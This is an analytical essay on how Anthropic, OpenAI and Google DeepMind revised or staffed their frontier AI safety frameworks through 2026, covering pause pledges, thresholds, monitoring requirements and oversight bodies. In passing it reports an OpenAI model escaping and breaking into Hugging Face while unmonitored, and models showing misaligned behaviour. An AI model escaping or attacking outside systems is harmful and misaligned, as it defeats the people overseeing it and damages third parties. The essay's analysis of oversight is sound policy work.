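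All three rest on the argument that if one lab stops while others carry on, the least careful labs set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone, and that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

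The argument has force, but every lab can make it. If they all accept it, none will pause, even if all of them would like to. The blurry thresholds are a weaker reason than they first appear, because Anthropic had already found a workable way to handle them. It applied the stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it couldn't rule out the danger. The strongest of the three reasons is that the highest security level is impossible to reach. Pausing until Anthropic reached it would have meant stopping permanently, which the company was never likely to do.

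TIME reported the change as Anthropic dropping its flagship safety pledge. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a forum post by someone at the company writing in a personal capacity, defended the change the same day. The writer expected people to be upset, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the RSP. Earlier versions had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. On this view, readers who thought Anthropic had bound itself irrevocably had misread the document.

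That is a good defence against the charge of breaking the policy's terms. Nobody has shown that Anthropic trained or released a model the old version forbade, and it announced the new one openly. The defence is weaker against the charge of breaking faith, because Anthropic had presented the RSP as something that would make it stop, and some people presumably took jobs there or held back from criticising it because they believed this. Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected to face a situation in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, though it wrote in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen".

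Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, narrowly sided with Anthropic. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. They valued the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, but noted that both still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. Their main worry was that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. The Future of Life Institute's finding that other leading labs had also retreated from promises to pause is consistent with this worry, but doesn't show that they copied Anthropic.

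Dario Amodei was chief executive both when Anthropic made the promise and when it dropped it, so no new leader imposed the change. Under the RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but doesn't need the Trust's consent. This case is evidence against the view that stable leadership protects a framework.

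### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in its first five months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2 April 2026) restored a small part of the pause by adding that the company would "strongly consider pausing" development or release even in cases its promises didn't cover. Version 3.2, of 29 April, gave the Trust power to demand an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This is the clearest tightening of the four, since the trustees can now order a review the company doesn't want.

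In version 3.3, dated 26 May, Anthropic changed its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help an expert-backed team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now it must be able to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. It isn't obvious whether the stricter capability requirement or the looser harm requirement will matter more in practice.

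Anthropic's definition of a "highly capable" model has mattered most, because both the promises to delay and the outside review requirement depend on it. In February, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Since April, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if the pace of progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

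In version 3.4, of 8 July, Anthropic changed the baseline that pace must double. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI would improve by 3 units a year without AI's help, that the fastest sustained rate before such help was 5, and that the actual rate is now 6. Under the April wording, the threshold is met because 6 is twice 3. Under the July wording, the rate must also be at least twice 5, or 10. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady overall pace is some reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. That reasoning is coherent, but it means AI could be responsible for half of all progress without meeting the threshold.

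In the same version, Anthropic narrowed internal access to the complete Risk Report. All staff with regular clearance used to be entitled to it. Now at least 200 employees are, and the rest see a lightly edited version. This is understandable, since the workforce is growing fast and the reports contain real secrets. But Anthropic relies on people who read the complete report to object if the public version leaves out too much, and there will be fewer of them. Anthropic did agree to disclose whenever it cuts something from the public version.

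### The pauses of November 2026

Anthropic paused nine months after giving up its promise to do so. Amodei had already argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that labs must slow down so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, Amodei proposed new laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and described steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. The company held back three different things, though news reports tended to treat them as one.

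Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main reasons were the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment, and no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026), and had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

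*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

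Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thought this slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over AI research, delaying full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

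The two claims are compatible. Lifland estimated how much later the danger would arrive, while Anthropic said it wanted the time for security and alignment. Six weeks of work on protecting the weights could be worthwhile even if the dangerous model arrives on nearly the same date. The estimate does show that this shouldn't count as slowing AI down much.

Sceptics doubted that even the six-week pause was genuine. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public pause would tempt somebody to blow the whistle. Outsiders can't settle this, because they don't know Anthropic's original schedule. The reassignment of staff is better evidence of sincerity, because it was a sacrifice whatever the schedule was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s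 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, granted that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when this hurts its own interests, and still considered its standards "woefully inadequate".

Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and Nolan reported that its shares rose about 7% after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but if investors were indifferent to the six-week delay, or welcomed it, we learn less from this pause about what Anthropic would do if stopping seriously harmed the company.

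### A rule or a choice?

Discretion let Anthropic act on its own weaknesses. Even the best-drafted capability threshold would not have revealed in November that its misuse filters were below standard, or that it should guard the weights better before it started training. Anthropic also didn't have to wait for people to settle whether some model was "highly capable". A rule can produce grudging compliance, too. OpenAI had a written duty to halt in August, but it paused only part of its work, which led to arguments about what "halt" meant. Anthropic stopped a whole training run, although it had no such duty in August or November, as far as its public commitments show.

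But if Amodei had decided in November to carry on, nobody outside would have known there was a decision to make. Under the old RSP, outsiders could at least have asked whether the safeguards for a given level were ready. A rival that would slow down only if Anthropic did could also plan around a published rule, whereas it learned of this delay after the delay had begun. A rule is most useful to a chief executive when a competitor's launch is a week away and the board is asking questions, because the chief executive can say the matter is already settled. Anthropic could have amended version 2.2 under that pressure, but doing so would have taken a board vote and a public notice.

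The weakest part of the November pauses is how they end. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the training delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, but he didn't say what would satisfy it. The people who privately decided to stop, or their replacements, will therefore also decide privately when to resume. Anthropic could keep its discretion over when to stop and still publish its conditions for restarting, such as how long its new filters must withstand paid attackers.

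## What happened at OpenAI when the people in charge of preparedness left?

OpenAI has rewritten its framework only once, while Anthropic rewrote its rules repeatedly under the same chief executive. But OpenAI has kept changing the people who apply its framework. It had three heads of preparedness between October 2023 and July 2026, with a gap of about ten months before the third. It tested its leading models throughout and published system cards for most of them, sometimes late. The duties it fell behind on were mostly those that no launch depended on, such as keeping the framework up to date.

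### Who left, and when

In 2023, OpenAI divided its safety work among three groups, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems would handle the safe release of models, Superalignment would work on aligning future AI smarter than people, and Preparedness would assess how dangerous OpenAI's models were. OpenAI has since dissolved Superalignment and put three successive leaders in charge of Safety Systems. It disputes a report that it disbanded Preparedness.

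| Date | Who left or changed jobs | What OpenAI did next |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The board dismisses Sam Altman, who returns five days later; three directors focused on AGI safety lose their seats | A new board takes over |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the leaders of Superalignment, resign | Dissolves the team, to which it had pledged 20% of its computing power |
| July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry, the first Head of Preparedness, moves to research on AI reasoning | Puts Joaquin Quiñonero Candela in charge |
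| October 2024 | Miles Brundage resigns | Breaks up AGI Readiness and moves its work to other teams |
| November 2024 | Lilian Weng, who led Safety Systems, leaves | Promotes Johannes Heidecke |
| March 2025 | Candela moves to a healthcare project | Spreads preparedness work over several teams |
| December 2025 | | Advertises for a Head of Preparedness |
| February 2026 | Joshua Achiam, leader of the Mission Alignment team, becomes "chief futurist" | Hires Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness; disbands Mission Alignment |
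| July 2026 | Achiam and Heidecke announce their exits; Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the SAG in 2025, leaves | Makes Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems, reporting to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety |
| End of July 2026 | Scandinaro stops being Head of Preparedness | Has leaders for each area of risk report to Jain |
| Early October 2026 | News breaks that David Robinson, who wrote safety reports, has resigned and that OpenAI has fired three safety researchers | Defends the firings |

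After OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman, he returned under pressure from employees and investors (Fortune, 2025). Fortune (2024) reported that the three safety-focused directors lost their seats at that time. OpenAI published the beta of its preparedness framework about four weeks later, so from the start, the directors who could reverse Altman's release decisions belonged to a board formed after the failed attempt to remove him.

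Several of the later exits had little to do with the framework. The Mission Alignment team had seven employees and existed to promote the company's mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Andrea Vallone, who is on Gizmodo's list of safety exits, led research related to mental health. Chloé Bakalar, who left in August 2026, was reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. These jobs may be very important, but none of the people in them ran the tests for biological or cyber risk. The framework depended much more on the heads of preparedness, the leaders of Safety Systems and the chair of the SAG.

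OpenAI did not publicly announce either of the first two changes at the top of the Preparedness team. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that the company had told staff about Mądry's move the week before. Candela's exit became public through a LinkedIn post about three weeks after it happened. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a former senior employee said that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all".

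The Safety and Security Committee lost people too. When OpenAI formed it in May 2024, five senior employees served alongside the directors. By April 2025, according to Obsolete, only two of the five, the head of security and the chief scientist, were still in the same or similar jobs. The committee's original safety specialists had all left or moved to other roles. They were Mądry, Weng and John Schulman, who had led alignment.

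### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* summarised the report. OpenAI had divided the team's work among existing teams, with separate teams taking cybersecurity and biological risks. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration" between research, safety and model development.

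OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", a spokesperson told Engadget (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). The spokesperson said OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. Engadget, which had repeated the report, apologised and said it now understood that the only change to the team was that Scandinaro had lost the post.

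The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. In both, the work continues, with different senior people responsible for different risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) pointed out that nobody disputes this arrangement and that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story. Nobody disputes that Scandinaro gave up the post, either. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI systems. Neither OpenAI's statement nor the press reports named a successor.

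Whether specialists with no head of their own are still a team depends partly on how "team" is defined. It is also unclear when the specialists took on these responsibilities. If Engadget is right, they already had them before July, and only their boss changed. The Financial Times account implies that OpenAI moved the responsibilities that month. Some of the work was certainly divided earlier, because when Candela stepped down in 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams already shared the preparedness work. It isn't clear whether OpenAI brought the work back together when it hired Scandinaro.

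The SAG still receives the test results for every area, and presumably Jain does too, so The Next Web went a little too far in arguing that no single team now has the whole picture. But the SAG's members have other senior jobs, and Jain also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work, whereas a Head of Preparedness could look full time for dangers that span several areas. For example, a model might be below High in AI self-improvement and still be good enough at hacking to tamper with OpenAI's research systems. The cyber leader and the self-improvement leader could each report their own results correctly and still miss the combined danger.

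OpenAI could make this change without breaking or amending its framework, because version 2 gives a role to the leader of the safety organisation but none to the Preparedness team. That leader's position changed in July. Zeff reported in Wired that chief research officer Mark Chen told staff the safety teams would now report to Glaese, who was already vice president of research and head of alignment. Jain was then interim head, though by August OpenAI's spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety". The head of safety, who is best placed to ask for a delay, therefore reports to an executive who is also responsible for research progress.

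### Which duties continued?

A framework survives in the sense that matters most if people keep doing what it requires after its champions leave. Four of OpenAI's duties leave at least some public trace: testing the models the framework covers, having the SAG review the results, publishing findings for major releases and, under version 2, reviewing the framework at least once a year. The table gives examples from each period. "Not visible" means outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did what it promised.

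| Period | Capability tests | SAG review | System card | Review of the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to July 2024, under Mądry | GPT-4o, in a single week | Not visible | Nearly three months after GPT-4o's launch | Not visible |
| July 2024 to March 2025, under Candela | Deep research, a web-searching tool | Not visible | Weeks after deep research's launch | Staff worked on version 2 |
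| March 2025 to January 2026, no announced head | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, both treated as High in biology | Mostly not visible | Yes for both; none for GPT-4.1 at launch | Version 2 published in April 2025 |
| February to July 2026, under Scandinaro | GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol, both treated as High in cybersecurity | Reported for GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes for GPT-5.3-Codex | Due by April 2026; no published result |
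| August to early December 2026, no announced head | GPT-6 Astra, rated Critical in cybersecurity | Reported for GPT-6 Astra | Yes for GPT-6 Astra | Rewrite promised but not published |

OpenAI tested its leading models whether or not it had a Head of Preparedness. It treated a model as High for the first time while the post was empty. It hired Scandinaro in the same month that it released GPT-5.3-Codex, so most of the testing behind its first High cyber rating probably happened before Scandinaro arrived. Its first Critical rating came just after Scandinaro gave up the post. The best-documented case of rushed testing, GPT-4o, happened while Mądry, the team's well-regarded founder, was in charge.

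The tests did not depend on any one leader staying, but the post of preparedness head may still matter. Models came much closer to the thresholds after 2024, so Mądry and Candela had fewer chances to give one a High rating. The people who designed the tests under Mądry may also have kept running them for years after he left.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI did them equally well. When Obsolete asked about the report that some testers were getting only days, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous". A former employee described a less orderly process in which staff worked in separate compartments, and said, "I could never really tell what we had promised". If someone who worked there couldn't tell, an outsider with only the system cards probably can't either.

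#### The overdue revision

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework is dated 15 April 2025, so its first yearly review fell due in April 2026. OpenAI may have held the review and decided to change nothing, since a review needn't lead to an amendment. But in February it had already conceded that its rule on misalignment safeguards was ambiguous and promised clearer wording.

In August, after the Hugging Face break-in and the first tests of Astra, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". At the end of September, the company was still working out how to codify its new practices for training models. On 18 November, it published an overview of its safeguards from training to release, but no new framework.

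OpenAI was therefore doing more than its framework required. In August it began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is strict and useful, but OpenAI announced it in a blog post. Amendments to the framework have to go through the SAG, but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to consult the SAG before relaxing a practice described only in a blog post.

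#### Money, people and computing power

In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1 to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. If that is right, the team received at most about a tenth of what OpenAI had promised.

The pledge was never part of the Preparedness Framework, and Superalignment did long-term research, so the shortfall doesn't prove that OpenAI also gave too few resources to its risk tests. The company has made no checkable numerical promise about resources for those tests. Leadership decides how much staff and equipment they get, and OpenAI doesn't publish the numbers, so readers can't tell whether more or fewer people worked on preparedness in 2026 than in 2024.

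The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 also required roughly 20%, though only of the computing power behind the models it monitored, while the pledge to Superalignment covered a share of the whole company's resources. OpenAI provided the computing power for monitoring but apparently not what it had pledged to Superalignment. This may be because it could withhold resources from Superalignment without delaying a product, whereas it had made monitoring a condition of continuing to train and test its best models. Withholding computing power from monitoring would therefore have stopped work the company badly wanted to do.

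OpenAI's other duties follow the same pattern. Its staff work on system cards and capability tests with a launch date to meet, and customers and reporters notice when a card is missing. Nobody outside the company notices if the yearly review is late or a team gets old hardware. In 2025, OpenAI removed yearly safety drills from its framework. When people who cared about this slower work left, their successors had no deadline for doing it.

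#### What outsiders cannot see

Most of the SAG's work is not public, and OpenAI did not name the group's members in version 2. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Agarwal had been running the SAG for about two months and was in charge of "all of the evaluation calls" about which safeguards were necessary. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported that Agarwal left in July 2026. Terms last one year, so someone else may already have become chair by then. If not, OpenAI lost its SAG chair, its head of safety systems and its Head of Preparedness within about a month, just before it had to make its first Critical decision.

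The SAG still existed. The system card for GPT-6 Astra refers to its recommendation, and in October the three fired researchers addressed an open letter to the SAG and the SSC, among others, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). But the SAG could have kept meeting and stopped disagreeing with anyone. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because OpenAI doesn't publish how often the SAG asked for more tests or recommended a delay, or how often the chief executive overruled it, before and after each departure.

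The four duties in the table don't capture another serious gap. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated the model. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on major training runs and models its staff were using, and had not extended it to every test that involved tools. The July reorganisation can't be to blame for the escape, which happened while OpenAI still had a Head of Preparedness and was only beginning to reorganise its safety teams.

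### Were the exits just ordinary turnover?

Many of the people who left OpenAI in 2026 did not work on safety. By August, twelve executives had left, according to a Business Insider tally cited by The Next Web. The leaders of the Sora video app, the science division and business applications all announced their exits in April, and the head of enterprise sales left in June, five months after returning to the company (Fortune, 2026). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, stepped down because of a chronic illness. One source told Axios that the departures were a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders.

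Some of the safety departures also look ordinary. Achiam left after nearly nine years and reportedly told staff that no specific incident had prompted the move, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026). Candela seemed delighted to be writing code again after years of managing, and announced the new job with "I'm an intern!" Gizmodo's generous reading of the pattern is that the industry is young and the places where it needs safety work keep changing.

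Turnover alone doesn't explain why OpenAI went about ten months without an announced Head of Preparedness, a period in which it released the first models it treated as High. Companies tend to fill the jobs they consider essential first. When Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, announced in August 2026 that she would leave, OpenAI had already chosen a replacement. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI also replaced Heidecke at once, though only with an interim leader.

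### Did the framework lose its defenders?

Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI over safety, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16 and that those who remained were "increasingly marginalized". Leike had made a similar complaint in May, saying that safety had "taken a backseat" at the company (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

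OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a week while Leike, Mądry, Weng, Schulman and Brundage all still worked there. Leike, who had already been disagreeing with the company's leaders, resigned within days of the launch. At least in this case, it seems more likely that people left because they had lost the argument than that standards fell because they left.

Their absence could still do damage later. OpenAI's framework depends heavily on judgment, so it matters who takes part in deciding whether a safeguard is sufficient or a rule is ambiguous. In February 2026 OpenAI adopted the less demanding interpretation of its misalignment rule. A Head of Preparedness with several years in the job might have objected, but the post had been empty for most of the previous year. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone else objected.

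Lawfare published an argument that the departures were themselves evidence that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety work. If Leike, Kokotajlo and their colleague Cullen O'Keefe sincerely believed that AI was extremely dangerous, the argument goes, they would have given up perhaps their best chance to do something about it only if OpenAI really had abandoned that commitment. The weak step is the assumption that OpenAI was the best place for them. A person can think OpenAI's safety work is decent and still expect to do more good elsewhere. Schulman left for Anthropic, a rival lab with its own safety programme, Brundage wanted to publish more freely, and Achiam planned to work on safe AI outside the big labs.

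Robinson's resignation bears more directly on the framework. Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026, Robinson argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care. Robinson blamed the culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. If Robinson is right, the company could follow every step in its framework and still be careless, because people in a hurry can complete a report without thinking hard about it.

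#### The firings of autumn 2026

OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It said that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Chan (2026) reported the researchers' side in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak had heard that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

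Outsiders can't settle who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the three shared. A lab needs to be able to punish leaks, especially when security against theft is one of its safeguards. But the researchers' main worry doesn't depend on their innocence. They wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as openly as before. OpenAI's framework lets any employee report a possible violation, but that helps little if the employees who know most are nervous about talking to anyone.

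OpenAI did go ahead with its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company, as the three had urged in their letter. On 16 November, about five weeks after the letter, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations had begun working inside the company to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes rules for discussions with employees and for resolving disputes.

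### Competition, and the case for integration

Chen and Robinson agree about the pace of work at OpenAI. In the July memo, Chen told staff that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence", that release cycles had become much shorter, and that safety now posed bigger coordination problems than ever. Chen saw this as a reason to put safety and research under one leader, while Robinson saw the pace itself as the problem.

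OpenAI was under commercial pressure to move at that pace. CTech put its annualised revenue in August at about $40 billion, behind an estimated $47 billion at Anthropic, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on the core business, and the company called its summer changes a streamlining process. Streamlining is not quite the same defence as integration, because a company streamlines to spend less effort on something, while Chen argued that integration would give safety staff more influence.

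OpenAI has a serious argument for integration. Chen said it would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A separate team that sees a model two weeks before launch can recommend only a delay or extra filters. If its members work with the people training the model, they can change the rewards that teach it to deceive months before launch. The Next Web added that a central risk team can become a place where a company files warnings and forgets them.

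Critics usually object that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and less power to delay a product. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported this criticism and noted that OpenAI had made a similar change less than two years earlier. Chen's decision to make another in 2026 suggests that the earlier change did not solve the problem. The 2026 change came in the same week that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, which the company said showed more worrying misaligned behaviour than earlier models.

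The first months went better for integration than its critics might have expected. Within weeks OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, and in September it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor results on alignment tests, a decision Jain explained in public. Critics had feared that an integrated team could no longer get decisions like these. But OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing security failure, and senators and reporters were watching. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the Hugging Face incident, though the company agreed that the incident had made them more urgent. Almost any safety team would have had more influence in those months, so a quiet year would be a fairer test of integration.

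Competition seems to explain the most about what happened at OpenAI. It can explain the short testing periods, the late cards and the clause that allows weaker safeguards after a rival's careless release. It also explains what happened at Anthropic, which gave up its promise to pause partly because rivals were racing ahead. Departures can't explain that change, because Anthropic's leaders stayed. Losing experienced people probably made the erosion at OpenAI worse, mainly in work without deadlines, but this is harder to show because so much of their influence was private. Ordinary turnover explains many of the individual exits but very little of what OpenAI did with the empty posts.

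### One company under one chief executive

Altman has run OpenAI for the whole life of the framework, so the departures test whether it survives changes among the people who carry it out. They provide almost no evidence about whether it would survive a change of chief executive. OpenAI is also a single case, with no comparison in which Leike and Mądry stayed. The models, the board and the framework itself all changed over the same three years, which makes the effect of the departures hard to separate from the effects of those changes.

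OpenAI went on testing models after each departure, but Altman remained chief executive, which makes it hard to tell why the testing continued. It may have become a habit that no longer depended on a particular leader's support. Or Altman may have wanted the tests, and they would have stopped if he hadn't. There is some doubt about his enthusiasm. In a New Yorker interview summarised by Tech Brew, he said that his "vibes don't match" much of traditional AI safety, and promised only that the company would go on running "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

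The two explanations would lead to different predictions only under a chief executive who found the framework a nuisance. Leadership appoints the members of the SAG for one-year terms, chooses the head of safety and decides how many people work on the tests. A new chief executive could therefore replace everyone who applies the framework within a year, without changing its text. Outsiders might not notice, because OpenAI doesn't publish the SAG's membership.

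## What happened at other labs when leadership changed?

Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind has changed its chief since publishing a framework. Its new head took over in August 2026, and as far as outsiders can tell, the lab applied its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) to the first major model it released afterwards. Anthropic passed a named safety post from one co-founder to another in 2024, and the post still exists. Meta and xAI went through bigger upheavals, but their frameworks were so vague about who decides on a release that a change of people could do little to weaken them.

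### Google DeepMind after Hassabis

On 5 August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, was taking over its daily operations and the development of Gemini, its main family of models. The lab no longer has its own chief executive. Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president and reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google.

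The change was milder than it sounds because Hassabis had already been moving away from day-to-day management and Kavukcuoglu was a senior insider. If the FSF keeps working, that may be partly because the old leadership hasn't entirely left.

But Kavukcuoglu was taking charge inside a public company at a bad time for anyone who wanted to slow a launch. According to Nolan, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its June target, senior researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was also leaving to start a company. He told the New York Times that a team working outside a public company has room to make decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest.

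### The framework Kavukcuoglu inherited

Google published all four versions of the FSF while Hassabis was chief executive. The dates in the table come from Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page.

| Version | Date | Added or tightened | Removed or loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Critical Capability Levels in four areas | |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | A section on models that deliberately undermine human control; a formal safety argument for every critical misuse level | Autonomy as a separate area |
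| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Harmful manipulation; approval before any external release of a model at a critical level | Numbers in the cyber and AI research thresholds; the section on governance |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Lower "tracked" levels; stronger security against insiders and well-funded thieves | A promise to update the framework yearly, now a promise to review it yearly |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) required internal approval for a model at a critical level only before "general availability", meaning a public release for production use without significant restrictions. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" when it released the model in March 2025. Under that wording, the label could have let Google release even a model at a critical level to the public without approval. Version 3.0 closed this gap by extending the rule to all external releases.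 It also covered large-scale internal use of models that reach Google DeepMind's thresholds for speeding up AI research.

But the thresholds got vaguer. In version 2.0, one cyber threshold was a reduction of at least 90% in the resources needed for a serious attack, and Google gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 rate of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration. Google replaced these with phrases such as "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which give outsiders much less basis for arguing about whether a threshold has been reached.

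Google also weakened its language on pausing. Version 2.0 said that if the available safeguards weren't enough, Google might put a model's release or further development on hold. The matching passage in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) omits this. Google still can't release a model at a critical level to outsiders until someone at the company accepts the remaining risk. For further development, it now requires only that the security around the model be adequate, which it may judge partly by what other companies do for similar models. Google didn't break a promise by dropping the old wording, which said only that it "may" pause.

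The most important edit for a change of leadership was to the rules on who decides. Version 2.0 of Google's framework listed three councils that might approve the company's response to a dangerous model. Version 3.0 had no governance section, and version 3.1 has a single paragraph, which describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated" but doesn't say who holds them. An unnamed "appropriate governance function" approves releases. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says readers can't learn who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also notes that the text now refers to "Google" where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind".

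Kavukcuoglu could therefore have changed who approves releases without editing the framework, and nobody outside the lab would have known. There is no sign that this happened, but the possibility makes an unchanged framework weak evidence that the process stayed the same.

### The first releases under Kavukcuoglu

Google released Gemini 4 Argon, its first major model after the change, in two steps. On 30 September it gave the model to members of its Fairwind Program, a group of vetted cybersecurity defenders. Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that more than 650 organisations had joined, and that these organisations and Google's own teams got a version without the cyber guardrails. On 13 October Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

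Under version 3.1, Google has to test a new frontier model against its capability levels before giving anyone outside the company access. Low-risk releases, "e.g. to a small number of trusted testers", are exempt if the governance function accepts the risk. Fairwind's members may well be trustworthy, but 650 organisations isn't a small number, and a model without cyber guardrails isn't obviously low-risk. So Google probably had to complete the full assessment by 30 September.

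Google DeepMind published the results in October in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report follows the framework closely, assessing the model against the critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, and against the tracked levels that Google had added only in April. Outside organisations also tested the model. Google found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, but that people remained involved and Argon wasn't significantly accelerating the work from end to end.

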